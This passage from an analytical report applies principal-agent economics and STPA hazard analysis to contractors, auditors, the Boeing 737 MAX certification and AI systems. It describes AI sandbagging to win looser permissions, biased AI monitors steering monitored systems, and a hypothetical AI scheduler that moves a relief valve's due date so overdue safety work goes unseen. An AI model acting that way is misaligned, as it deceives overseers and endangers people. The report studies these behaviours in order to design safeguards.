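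A single cap is also not enough if the principal doesn't know whether the agent will want to go higher or lower than the principal would. A contractor paid per overhaul, for example, may want to service valves too early. Laussel and Long (2019) studied voters who know neither the conditions a future politician will face nor what that politician will want. The voters do best to set both a floor and a cap, with a wider range between them when conditions are harder to predict.

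### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

An agent's abilities may be as uncertain as its goals. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat both as unknown, with AI systems in mind. In their framework, a system's type includes its preferences, the actions it can carry out and what it can learn about the state. They count behaviour as evidence of preferences if it is consistent enough to be described in terms of preferences.

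The framework depends on more capable types being able to imitate less capable ones, but not the reverse. A system that can solve a hard problem can also fail it on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a system that can't solve it has no way to pass.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle for this setting, so the designer can limit the search to schemes in which each system does best by reporting truthfully and then doing as instructed. A "report" can be anything the designer observes before deciding on rewards or permissions, such as a test score or conduct during a trial period. The designer has to check honesty and obedience together, because a system might feign weakness to win looser supervision and then use the ability it hid.

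They apply this to the practice of basing an AI system's permissions on its evaluation results. The set-up is the same as in the valve example, with a uniform state and squared losses, except that each system also has a highest action it can take. For example, the action could be the size of a repair order, with a weak system able to handle orders up to 0.75 and a strong one up to 1.

Suppose first that the strong system has a bias of 0.1 and the weak one a bias of 0.3. If the plant knew which system it had, it would cap the strong one at 0.9 and the weak one at 0.7. It can get the same result without knowing by setting the cap at 0.9 if the system passes a hard test and at 0.7 if it fails. The weak system would like the looser cap but can't pass, and the strong one gains nothing by failing.

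If the biases are swapped, the plant would like to cap the strong system at 0.7 and let the weak one use its full range of 0.75. The strong system can then deliberately fail the test to get the looser cap. If the two are equally likely, the plant can do no better than a cap of 0.75 for both, so running the test doesn't help.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. When more capable systems are less biased, evaluation lets the designer do as well as if it knew each system's type. When they are more biased, evaluation does not improve on the best common cap. If bias first rises and then falls with capability, the best scheme sets the same cap for systems of intermediate capability and gives more freedom to those that prove they are very capable.

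These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the designer knows exactly how bias varies with capability, so testing a system's ability also reveals its goals. They also assume that every system observes the state perfectly, acts as if it knows what its score will lead to, and is biased, if at all, toward more than the designer wants. The designer sets only upper limits and keeps to its announced policy. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how bias varies with capability in real AI systems, so it would be a mistake to read either result as a forecast.

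The second result is still a useful warning, because safety policies at AI companies generally demand stricter safeguards as measured capability rises. In the model, any schedule that tightens as the score rises rewards deliberate failure. Such a policy needs tests that a system can't fail on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues mention that adding a little noise to an AI model may bring out abilities it is hiding.

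### Better goals and better-understood goals

In a second application, every system can take any action and only the bias is unknown. A developer chooses between training methods. One may produce a lower bias on average, which Bergemann and colleagues call better mean alignment. Another may leave the developer less uncertain about the bias, which they call interpretability and measure by the variance. Any system can claim to have any bias, so tests of ability reveal nothing about its bias.

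Under these conditions they prove that a single cap is at least as good as any menu of permitted sets, and that the best cap is

a = 1 − √(average bias² + variance)

The proof requires that no possible bias is negative or larger than the cap. The contractors' biases of 0.1 and 0.4 meet this condition, and the formula gives their cap of 0.71.

Mean alignment and interpretability are substitutes because they affect the cap only through the sum under the square root. Halving that sum lets a developer loosen the cap by the same amount whether the reduction comes from better goals or from less uncertainty about them.

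They are complements in value, meaning that progress on one makes progress on the other worth more. Applying the loss formula to two training methods with the same average bias shows this effect. With the first method, the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below the average. With the second, it is certain to equal the average.

| Average bias | Loss if uncertain | Loss if certain | Gain from certainty |
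|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 |
| 0.3 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 | 0.0009 |
| 0.4 | 0.0726 | 0.0747 | −0.0021 |

Knowing the system's bias for certain is worth about seven times as much to the designer when the average bias is 0.1 as when it is 0.3. The designer gives a better-aligned system more freedom and therefore has more to lose from misjudging it.

In the last row, certainty makes the designer worse off. The cap already limits the damage from a bias of 0.5, while a bias of 0.3 leaves some useful discretion. When the bias is known to be 0.4, the designer loses the chance of that discretion. This result depends on measuring interpretability by variance. An interpretability tool in the ordinary sense would reveal whether this particular system has a bias of 0.3 or 0.5. The designer could then set the cap accordingly, and the average loss would fall to 0.069. The result is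 therefore not a reason to avoid learning a system's goals.

The limits a developer plans to set can also change which training method looks best. In one of their examples, a developer who plans to give the system full discretion chooses a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A developer who plans to use the best cap accepts a higher standard deviation, about 0.20, to lower the average bias to 0.28.

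### Using one system to discipline another

Bergemann and colleagues also consider schemes with several AI systems. In one, the designer scores each system's report by how well it predicts what the others report. If different types hold different beliefs about the other systems, and the designer can offer rewards of any size without giving anything up, the designer can set rewards so that any behaviour the systems are capable of is an equilibrium. But the designer has to know what each type believes, and there may be other equilibria in which the systems behave badly.

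In another scheme, two systems have opposing biases and the designer ties each one's reward to the difference between their actions. That difference reveals both biases, and the rewards then cancel them almost completely. This works only if the designer knows a formula that links one bias to the other.

In the most practical case, a weak AI system monitors a strong one. The monitor can tell how biased the strong system is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but it doesn't know the state and can't do the job itself. The monitor may also be biased. The human can let the monitor do one of three things: approve the strong system or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5, choose the strong system's permitted range, or set the strong system's rewards. For a strong system with a bias of 0.2, the human's losses are as follows.

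| Monitor's bias | Approve or replace | Set the range | Set the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.090 |

When an unbiased monitor sets the range, the loss is b² − 4b³/3, as in the valve example. If the monitor controls rewards, it can eliminate the loss by exactly offsetting the strong system's bias. But a monitor with a bias of 0.3 uses that control to steer the strong system towards its own objective. In that case, the human does best to let the monitor only approve or replace.

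In theory, the human can get the perfect result even from a biased monitor, as long as the human knows how large the monitor's bias could be. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias in the strong system. If the monitor chooses the wrong schedule, that schedule also makes two extreme actions, far outside the normal range, attractive to the strong system. The monitor dislikes those actions more than it likes getting its own way, so it chooses the schedule that cancels the strong system's actual bias.

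The proof assumes that the monitor diagnoses the strong system's bias perfectly. Suppose the extremes are at 1.8 and −0.8 and an honest monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05. The strong system then takes action 1.8 in one case out of twenty, and the human's average loss is 0.036, which is worse than the 0.029 from a plain cap at 0.8. An STPA analyst would object to the scheme even without this calculation, because it relies on keeping a dangerous action available and making it tempting.

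## Supervisors with interests of their own

The audit made careful inspection affordable, but only because the auditor told the plant the truth. A contractor who fails an audit has a reason to ask for a more favorable report. The auditor may have reasons to agree, such as friendship or the hope of a job with the contractor.

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) added supervisors with interests of their own to the basic principal-agent model. In its three-level hierarchy, the agent does the work, the supervisor learns something about it that the principal can't see, and the principal acts on the supervisor's report. Tirole's examples include a manager, a foreman and a worker, and a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

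If the principal can see everything that passes between the supervisor and the agent, the supervisor causes no difficulty. The principal pays the supervisor the same salary whatever it reports, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. The principal can then write the agent's contract as if it had seen the evidence itself, as the plant did in the earlier calculations.

The difficulty comes from what Tirole calls hidden transfers, favours the principal can't observe. In one example, a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and can always report fewer than there were. If a bad report costs the worker money, the two can agree on a good report and share what they save. When the principal sees only that the goods arrived, no contract can make the engineer report truthfully, and there is no point in hiring an engineer.

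Tirole expected most of these favours to be non-monetary. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly as evidence that such coalitions exist. Foremen there usually sided with their workers, and the foremen's superiors found it very hard to learn what was happening in the workshops.

### What an honest report must be worth

The contractor earns $12,500 for passing an audit and nothing for failing one, so after a failure it would give up anything worth less than that for a false pass. A secret favour is usually worth less to the auditor than it costs the contractor.

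Let s be what the contractor loses if the auditor reports the failure, and k the fraction of a favour's value that reaches the auditor. Let R be how much better off the auditor is after reporting the failure than after hiding it. The auditor will report if

R ≥ k × s

If a favour is worth half as much to the auditor as it costs the contractor, the reward R must be at least 6.25. If R were 4, the contractor could offer a favour that cost it 10 and was worth 5 to the auditor. Both would gain, and the plant would pay a bonus for a failed audit.

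Without any reward, the audit can stop working altogether. Suppose the contractor can always buy silence with a favour that costs it 6.25. A careful contractor nets 1.875 a quarter on average and a hasty one 6.875, so the contractor will be hasty, and the plant will pay the full bonus every quarter and get nothing for it.

The plant can prevent this by paying the auditor 6.25 for every failure the auditor proves. A careful contractor fails one audit in ten, so the rewards average 0.625 a quarter. An auditor who doesn't mind risk would accept a salary lower by that amount, but a risk-averse one would want extra pay. In Tirole's model, *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) finds this trade-off between preventing side deals and insuring the supervisor against risk.

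The reward must depend on evidence the auditor cannot invent, such as the stuck valve itself. Otherwise the auditor could earn 6.25 by failing good work, or threaten to fail it unless the contractor paid. A contractor who expects to fail even when the work is good has no reason to be careful.

An auditor can also accept a favour in return for not auditing at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this case. If both sides know that the contractor was hasty, an audit would cost the contractor 11.25 on average. Half of that is 5.625, which equals the auditor's expected reward for doing the audit. If the audit also takes effort worth 1, the auditor does better by skipping it, and the plant has to raise the reward to about 7.4 to prevent the deal.

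Another option is to make favours less valuable. Tirole argues that long relationships make side deals easier to enforce, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. If rotating auditors reduced k to one fifth, a reward of 2.5 would be enough to prevent a false report.

The plant should also consider how much a false pass is worth. Auditing one quarter in ten for a bonus of 125 saves money, but it makes a single false pass ten times as valuable. The plant must then make reporting a failure worth 62.5 to the auditor. Tirole likewise concludes that the threat of coalitions limits the incentives an organisation can use, and that organisations respond by relying on impersonal rules. An auditor who must record the pressure at which each valve opened has less discretion to sell than one asked for a general opinion.

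Tirole notes that hidden deals do no harm when the supervisor is indifferent to risk and bears the whole financial result. At the plant, the auditor would have to pay for accidents, but would run out of money paying for a burst vessel, just as the contractor did.

### One agent, several principals

In Tirole's model, everyone ultimately works for one principal. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study several principals who independently try to influence the same agent. They prove that the principals together pay no more than necessary for whatever action the agent takes. But that action is efficient only if the principals, acting together, could have secured the ideal action at the price they would pay if nothing were hidden.

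The formula for the agent's share of output shows what can go wrong. With one principal, the best share was 1 / (1 + rσ²c″), where rσ²c″ reflects risk and the burden of effort. Now let n principals divide the value of the output, with principal i receiving a fraction bᵢ. Each offers the agent a fixed fee and a share αᵢ of the measured output, taking the other offers as given. The best choice for each is

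αᵢ = bᵢ − rσ²c″ α

where α is the sum of all the shares. Adding up these equations for all n principals gives

α = 1 / (1 + n rσ²c″)

If rσ²c″ is 1, a single principal offers the agent half the output, but three principals together offer only a quarter, so the agent makes half as much effort as it would for one principal. A principal that weakens its own incentive exposes the agent to less risk and can therefore pay a lower fixed fee. It keeps that saving, while the other principals share the loss from the reduced effort.

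The revelation principle, which simplified the plant's search for a contract, also fails when an agent has several principals. The agent's view of one principal's contracts depends on what the others have offered, so asking the agent its type no longer reveals everything relevant.

An AI agent typically has at least three principals: the developer that trained it, the company that deploys it and the user who gives it tasks. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is relative to a principal, so the same system may be well aligned with one and misaligned with another. LaCroix treats this as a separate source of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and people's lack of information about the system.

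The user whose calendar assistant told colleagues about a medical appointment wanted the appointment kept private. The employer that deployed the assistant may have wanted colleagues to know why a meeting had moved, and the developer may mainly have wanted the assistant to finish tasks without generating complaints. Training the assistant to follow instructions more faithfully wouldn't settle whose instructions it should follow.

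Common agency only partly describes this. In common agency, the principals make their offers simultaneously, whereas a developer trains the system before anyone else instructs it. The developer can train the system to rank its principals, for example by following the employer on scheduling and the user on health. This ranking replaces some of the competition with a hierarchy, but the principals still compete over anything it doesn't cover. They also compete over the ranking itself, because employers choose which assistant to buy.

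The employee may not have chosen the assistant. In another article, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) describe delegated common agency, in which several parties voluntarily give one agent the right to make certain decisions for them. This description fits the employer better than an employee who has to use whatever the employer bought.

LaCroix also separates "shareholders", who create, deploy, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. In this account, the most consequential misalignment arises when the two groups are different people. The common agency model leaves out anyone who can't offer the agent an incentive, such as the plant's neighbours. STPA includes them because it counts their losses whether or not they control anything.

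LaCroix argues that alignment should become harder as systems become more general and serve more varied people. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem. By contrast, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has a narrow objective and few people whose wishes could conflict.

### Several controllers of one process

STPA represents an agent with several principals as a process with several controllers. An action that is safe by itself may be unsafe in combination with another controller's action, so the analyst has to examine the combinations. Leveson and Thomas imagine airlines that each choose their own best schedule and all try to land at Chicago, New York or Heathrow at five o'clock. The remedy is to have a higher-level controller, air traffic control, above the airlines.

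Supervisors can give conflicting commands even when they want the same thing. For example, the control room might tell a contractor to leave a relief valve in service because pressure is rising, while the maintenance manager says to remove it for an overdue test. Both want to prevent a burst, and a shared pressure reading would probably end the disagreement. If the control room wanted to keep the vessel running to meet a production target, the maintenance manager could show it the same reading and the disagreement would remain, even though the control structure diagram is identical in both cases.

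Controllers can also leave gaps when each assumes that another is responsible. For example, the published safety documents named nobody as responsible for pausing and restricting AI models. The usual remedy in STPA is to assign the responsibility to a particular controller. The economic model suggests why a controller with a clear assignment might still neglect it.

Suppose two auditors independently check the same valves, and each audit catches a hasty contractor nine times in ten. The second auditor then finds something new only about one time in eleven. If the plant rewards the second auditor only for failures that the first one missed, the reward must be ten times as large to make the work equally worthwhile. An auditor on a fixed salary who trusts a colleague has even less reason to look, and the colleague may reason the same way. The same problem could arise among AI agents that check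 one another's work.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators found that flight control software called MCAS contributed to both. It relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down when that sensor was wrong.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. The FAA has delegated such work for more than fifty years because manufacturers know their own products and its own staff is limited. The employees who act for it are called authorized representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, gives a detailed account of how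 this worked. These were the main links in the control structure:

| Controller | Controlled party | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Boeing | Rules, delegated tasks, penalties | Certification documents |
| FAA | Authorized representatives | Guidance on how to show compliance | Limited technical questions |
| Boeing managers | Authorized representatives | Appointment, pay, supervision | Findings and concerns |
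| Boeing managers | Design engineers | Design goals, schedule | Designs, test results |
| Authorized representatives | Design engineers | Approval or objection | Designs, test results |

Boeing's managers controlled both the engineers and the people who checked their work, and these were sometimes the same people. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) quotes the government's inspector general as finding that a Boeing engineer might work on a design and then approve it for the FAA.

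The feedback from the representatives to the FAA failed most clearly. In 2016, a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim because MCAS kept activating. A representative questioned whether airline pilots could counteract it. Boeing reviewed the concern, decided that the design violated no real requirement and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA, and no rule required anyone to.

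Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

### What control explains and what interests explain

Even if every representative had been honest and unafraid, the FAA could have missed the problem. The representative in 2016 spoke up, but to Boeing. Under the delegation programme, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's technical experts. The FAA had a sensible reason for this, to reduce the number of enquiries its experts had to answer. It also had only about 45 people, 24 of them engineers, to oversee some 1,500 representatives.

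For the FAA, this is a class 2 scenario, in which a controller acts unsafely because it lacks information. An STPA analyst could have found the weak link before either crash without knowing what anyone wanted. An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General supports this reading. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

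People might have avoided the channels they had for reasons that a missing channel doesn't explain. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure, and more than 520 took part. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that 39% had encountered it, and that 80% of those had encountered it more than once. The wording for the 39% varies between having "experienced" undue pressure and having "perceived potential" undue pressure. Among respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

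Boeing's chief executive emphasised another result, that 97% understood the process for reporting undue pressure. This is reassuring about training, since nearly everyone had the right process model of the procedure, but not about incentives, since more than a quarter still thought that using it might hurt them.

Tirole's condition applies here without any bribery. In the plant example, half of each favour's value was lost because the contractor had to hide it. Boeing openly paid and supervised its representatives, so a manager could reward or punish them with almost no such loss, and k was presumably close to 1. The FAA could also offer them less than before. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact there. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that, under the earlier one, they would have lost their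 livelihood if they hadn't made decisions as the FAA would. Under the later system, Boeing appointed and managed the engineers.

The survey is limited evidence about the crashes. Only about a third of the representatives took part, and those who had felt pressure may have been more eager or more afraid to answer. The figures also don't connect pressure to any decision about MCAS. Boeing's response in 2016 may have reflected a sincere but mistaken belief about how quickly pilots would react, which would be a flaw in a process model.

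An internal email from 2013 is stronger evidence of interests. According to the email, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative approved describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. Even so, the email shows a reason to want the FAA to see the software as less new than it was, and better communication channels wouldn't remove that reason.

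The two explanations call for different fixes, and either fix could fail alone. A direct line to the FAA is of little use to a representative who is worried about a promotion, and job protection doesn't help if an adviser doesn't pass the concern on. An international review that the FAA commissioned recommended both, in the form of open communication with FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

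Penalties could change Boeing's own incentives, but they have been small. In 2015, the company agreed to pay $12 million, about five hours of its 2018 gross profit, to settle several earlier enforcement cases. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing later settled two cases of alleged undue pressure for $1.21 million, and that a 2020 law allows larger penalties for such pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee has since described undue pressure at Boeing as a continuing problem that the FAA was investigating.

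The FAA is also a supervisor, with the public as its principal and Boeing as the agent, and it had pressures of its own. In a survey of its aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so the true share could be quite different. But the House committee also found cases in which the FAA's own technical experts had given a warning and senior managers sided with Boeing against them, including one about the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

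## Adding agency analysis to the steps of STPA

Analysts can use STPA to find a missing channel, like the one between Boeing's representatives and the FAA, and agency theory to find where people have no reason to use a channel. A combined method has to specify when to use each, and what to do when fixing one problem causes the other.

### Earlier combinations

Safety researchers have already combined STAMP with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *A STAMP-Game model for accident analysis in oil and gas industry* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2024) examines the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England. A tank overflowed with petrol after its automatic gauge and independent high-level switch both failed. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

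The study begins with a STAMP analysis of nine parties, from the depot's control room to its board. The high-level switch worked only if a padlock held its test handle in position, and nobody put the padlock back after a test. Motherwell, the contractor that supplied the switch, knew little about the padlock's importance because the manufacturer hadn't explained it. The gauge had failed 14 times since August, and Motherwell never investigated the cause.

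Meng and colleagues then reduce the nine parties to two players. A supervisor chooses full or partial supervision, and the company under it chooses full or partial protection. Supervision and protection cost money, but a company that chooses partial protection risks fines and is more likely to have an accident. They solve for the probabilities of each choice at which neither player would gain by changing its own, then vary the model's inputs. In their model, the supervisor supervises fully more often when protection is expensive, and less often when fines are high. *A STAMP-Game model for accident analysis of an oil spill* analyzes a 2010 explosion in Dalian, China, the same way, with the government and companies as players.

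This method adds the payoffs that STAMP lacks, but only at a very coarse level. "Partial protection" covers both leaving a padlock off through ignorance and skimping on a repair to save money, which need different remedies. The method also starts from an accident that has already happened.

Electricity researchers have tried something similar with power grids. *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* describes work that combines control theory with mechanism design, the economics of designing rules for self-interested parties, and suggests applying the lessons to AI. Most research on AI agents draws mainly on one tradition or the other. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on agency economics and the common law of agency, while Barrett and colleagues and Carlucci and colleagues start from systems safety.

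None of this gives an STPA analyst a step to follow when a controller may prefer the unsafe action. The procedure below is original to this report. Its parts come from the STPA and principal-agent literatures, but nobody has tried the whole procedure on a real system.

### What matches and what is missing

The short table in the first section listed only matching terms. A fuller version shows what STPA and principal-agent theory would each have to borrow from the other.

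| Agency theory | STPA | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Higher controller | A principal bears the result, but a higher controller may not |
| Agent | Lower controller | STPA also covers machines that have no objective |
| Contract | Control actions and standing rules | A contract sets rewards in advance, but a controller can give orders as events unfold |
| Signal | Feedback | A signal is useful if it reveals conduct, and feedback if it reveals the state of the process |
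| Delegation set | Limits on a controller's actions | Very little |
| Hidden action | Missing feedback about a lower controller | Agency theory expects the agent to exploit the gap |
| Hidden type | Incomplete process model of a lower controller | The agent may gain by keeping the model incomplete |
| Supervisor | Controller in the middle | A supervisor may sell its report |
| Several principals | Several controllers of one process | STPA checks whether their actions combine safely, and agency theory checks their incentives |
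| Payoffs, incentive constraint, agency rent | No counterpart | STPA can record a goal, but not what it is worth |
| Best alternative to the job | No counterpart | STPA does not ask whether the controller would take the job |
| No counterpart | Hazards | Agency theory counts only the cost of the final result |
| No counterpart | Delays in the control loop | The basic models fix the order of moves and nothing arrives late |
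| No counterpart | Mistaken beliefs about the process | The basic models let an agent be unsure, but give it the right odds |
| No counterpart | Instructions that go astray | The agent always knows the contract |

STPA and principal-agent theory can fill each other's gaps. STPA can identify the dangerous actions that an economic model has to take as given, and analysts can use the economic model to determine which of those actions a controller has reason to choose. An economist working alone might design a good bonus for a contractor but miss that the contractor never receives the inspection schedule.

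### The procedure

The addition has five steps, which run alongside the usual four.

1. For each controller in the diagram, record its objective, its options, what it knows that its superior doesn't, and which signals its superior sees.
2. For each unsafe control action, add a class 1 scenario in which the controller's beliefs are right, it has the authority and means to act safely, and the unsafe action still pays.
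3. Compare what the controller gets from the unsafe action with what it gets from the safe one.
4. If the unsafe action wins or comes close, write requirements on payoffs, information, permitted actions or the choice of controller.
5. Treat every requirement as a new control action, and look for ways in which it could be unsafe.

The analyst already writes down each controller's responsibilities in the control structure, and should record its objective there too, on a separate line, because the two can differ. The contractor's responsibility is to keep the valves working, but its objective is to earn as much as possible for as little work as possible. If a controller answers to several parties, the record should name them all.

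A controller's options are the easiest part of the record to get wrong. The insurer, for example, overlooked that the hospital could admit more patients. STPA's four ways for an action to be unsafe can also serve as prompts for what a controller might do instead of what its superior asked. The contractor can skip a test, test a valve at a dangerous moment, test it late or stop the test early. The analyst should apply the same prompts to reports, because a contractor can also leave out a fault or report it after receiving the bonus.

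The new scenario has a fixed form: "The controller knows that [context], could [safe action], and instead [unsafe action], because this gives it [benefit]." Each blank rules out a different explanation. A contractor who doesn't know that the valve is due needs better information, and one who has no key to the valve house needs a key. An ambiguous order can also look like a conflict of interest. The analyst can tell the two apart by asking whether the controller would act differently if its superior explained exactly what the order meant, since an explanation would not change the behavior of a contractor who wants to go home.

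Sometimes the benefit comes from another controller's decision, such as a decision to pay a bonus for signatures. If that decision is an unsafe control action, Thomas advises analysts to add it to the list and analyse it in turn.

The comparison in step 3 is the incentive constraint, using the controller's own beliefs about the payoffs and the chances of detection. An analyst with no figures can still ask whether each safeguard strengthens or weakens the controller's incentive to comply. With rough figures, it is more useful to find the point at which the controller's decision would change and estimate how far the plant is from that point.

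The four kinds of requirement correspond to the main results from the economic models. The plant can change what the contractor gains from each action, or improve the signal about what the contractor did. If neither is enough, it can restrict what the contractor can do, or give the decision to someone else. Requirements on permitted actions, such as the lock on the vessel, need the least knowledge of motives.

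### The contractor with a safety bonus

Suppose the plant already pays the contractor a $30,000 bonus for each quarter without an incident. An analyst reading the contract could easily record the bonus as a safeguard, since it rewards safety and costs the plant a lot.

The contractor wants income and dislikes effort. It can inspect carefully or hastily, and only it knows which it did. The manager sees signed reports and the incident record. The unsafe control action is that the contractor doesn't properly test a relief valve when the test is due and the vessel is in service. In the new scenario, the contractor knows the test is due and has the time and tools to do it, but skimps on it to save $10,000 of work.

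In the earlier example, careful work leads to a quiet quarter with probability 0.95, so the contractor nets 0.95 × 30 − 10 = 18.5. Hasty work leads to one with probability 0.75 and costs nothing, so the contractor nets 0.75 × 30 = 22.5. The analyst should therefore expect the contractor to work hastily despite the safety bonus.

The bonus must rise to at least 50 to satisfy the constraint with the contractor's original two options, but the list of options should also include concealment. Suppose the contractor can hide half of all incidents at no cost, perhaps by quietly fixing a small leak. The plant then pays the bonus for quarters without a reported incident, and the contractor has four choices.

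| What the contractor does | Bonus of 30 for no reported incident | Bonus of 50 for no reported incident | Bonus of 15 for a passed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, honest reports | 18.5 | 37.5 | 3.5 |
| Careful work, hidden incidents | 19.25 | 38.75 | 3.5 |
| Hasty work, honest reports | 22.5 | 37.5 | 1.5 |
| Hasty work, hidden incidents | 26.25 | 43.75 | 1.5 |

With the larger bonus, the contractor still works hastily and now has more to gain from hiding the result. A bonus of 100 would make careful work worthwhile for the contractor, but no bonus of this kind can encourage honest reporting, because every hidden incident raises the chance of collecting it. The plant would also lose feedback it needs, as it would with a bonus for few reported faults.

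The audit bonus in the last column works better because the contractor nets more from careful work and gains nothing by hiding an incident. The plant also pays less. It pays 13.5 plus the auditor's fee for careful work, compared with an average of 26.25 under the original contract to a contractor who works hastily and hides incidents.

The analyst can now write the requirements:

- On payoffs, the plant shall pay for passed audits and not for quarters without reported incidents.
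- On information, the test rig shall send each valve's opening pressure straight to the plant, and the auditor shall choose valves by lot.
- On permitted actions, the maintenance system shall not accept a signature without a pressure reading.
- On the choice of controller, the plant shall not give the contractor other work that pays by the unit during an inspection round.

All four create new control actions, so the procedure now returns to ordinary STPA. The auditor has to open relief valves to check them. If the auditor removes one while the vessel is in service, the vessel has no protection, and the incentive scheme has caused the hazard it was meant to prevent. The plant therefore also needs to require that audits take place during shutdowns or with a substitute valve fitted. The economic model would not have led to this requirement, because it represents an audit only as a signal with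 a probability.

The payoffs also leave out timing. If the contractor skimps in the first week of the quarter and the audit comes in the last, a stuck valve may go unnoticed for twelve weeks. The contract can therefore give the contractor a good reason to be careful and still leave the plant exposed when the contractor is careless. With direct pressure readings, the manager can see a missing test the same day. The auditor also needs a reason to report honestly, as the discussion of collusion showed, so the auditor gets a record and a set of scenarios too.

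### An AI scheduler with an unknown objective

The contractor was an easy case because the plant could guess what it wanted. Suppose the plant instead uses an AI system to schedule maintenance. The scheduler reads data from the valves, decides which to overhaul and when, and keeps the list of due dates. The manager sees the schedule and a log of finished work, but not why the scheduler chose each date.

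The developers intended the scheduler to balance the cost of maintenance against the harm from an accident, but they can't be sure it learned to do this. The analyst can list several objectives that would fit what the plant's staff know about it. The measures in the training process and on the manager's dashboard are sensible places to look. Based on these measures, the scheduler in this example might be trying to reduce lost production, overdue work orders, or the manager's changes to its schedules.

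The unsafe control action is that the scheduler postpones the overhaul of a relief valve when the data show the valve is sticking and the vessel is in service. An overhaul this week would stop production for eight hours and leave three other jobs overdue. In ten weeks, the valve could be overhauled during the annual shutdown without stopping production. The scheduler could overhaul the valve now, wait and leave the job on the overdue list, or move the due date so that the job no longer counts as overdue.

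Suppose the manager changes half of the schedules that include an extra shutdown and one in five that show an overdue valve, but never notices a moved date. Each of the three actions then has a score under each candidate objective, and lower scores are better.

| Possible objective | Overhaul now | Wait | Move the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce hours of lost production | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce overdue work orders | 3 | 1 | 0 |
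| Reduce changes by the manager | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

All three objectives lead to an unsafe choice, though none involves a wish to cause harm. Moving the date scores best or joint best under each one. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* argues that this keeps happening in AI systems because nothing in their architecture brings them back into balance, rather than because somebody chose a bad objective. Market prices adjust, but a count of overdue orders stays the same until a person changes it.

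The next step is to find requirements that lead to the overhaul whichever objective is the real one. The plant might count an overdue relief valve as ten overdue orders, forbid the scheduler to move due dates, or add a lock that stops the vessel two weeks after the valve begins to stick.

| Requirement | If it reduces lost production | If it reduces overdue orders | If it reduces changes |
|---|---|---|---|
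| Count the valve as ten orders | Waits or moves the date | Moves the date | Moves the date |
| Forbid moved dates | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Both of these | Waits | Overhauls | Waits |
| Forbid moved dates and add the lock | Overhauls within two weeks | Overhauls within two weeks | Overhauls within two weeks |

Changing the score works only if the scheduler's objective depends on that score, and only after the plant has blocked the easier way to improve it. The lock works for all three objectives because it removes the option of waiting ten weeks. It would limit the damage even if the scheduler's objective were to make the vessel burst, because the scheduler could still leave the overhaul unscheduled, but the plant would then have a stopped vessel instead of an unprotected one.

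The lock also depends on information about the valve. If the scheduler decides what counts as sticking, it has a fourth option, classifying the valve as healthy, so the raw pressure data must reach the lock without passing through the scheduler. The plant could also change the controller by letting a simple program set dates for relief valves and leaving the AI system to schedule pumps and filters.

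An STPA analyst would then look for problems the lock could cause. A cold week might cause twenty valves to stick, and stopping twenty vessels at once could be more dangerous than a short delay, so somebody needs the authority to grant exceptions. But if the scheduler can request exceptions, it may request so many that a tired manager approves them all. The list of unsafe control actions therefore needs separate entries for the manager's approvals.

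The candidate objectives are also useful for testing. In a simulated week with no other jobs waiting and no way to move dates, a scheduler whose objective is to reduce overdue orders would overhaul the valve at once, while one whose objective is to reduce downtime would still wait. Running this case could rule out one of the objectives, if the system behaves in the simulator as it would in the plant. Carlucci and colleagues recommend pairing evaluations of AI models with hazard analysis of the systems around them. A practical way to do this would be to use the hazard analysis to identify which choices matter, then test what the model chooses.

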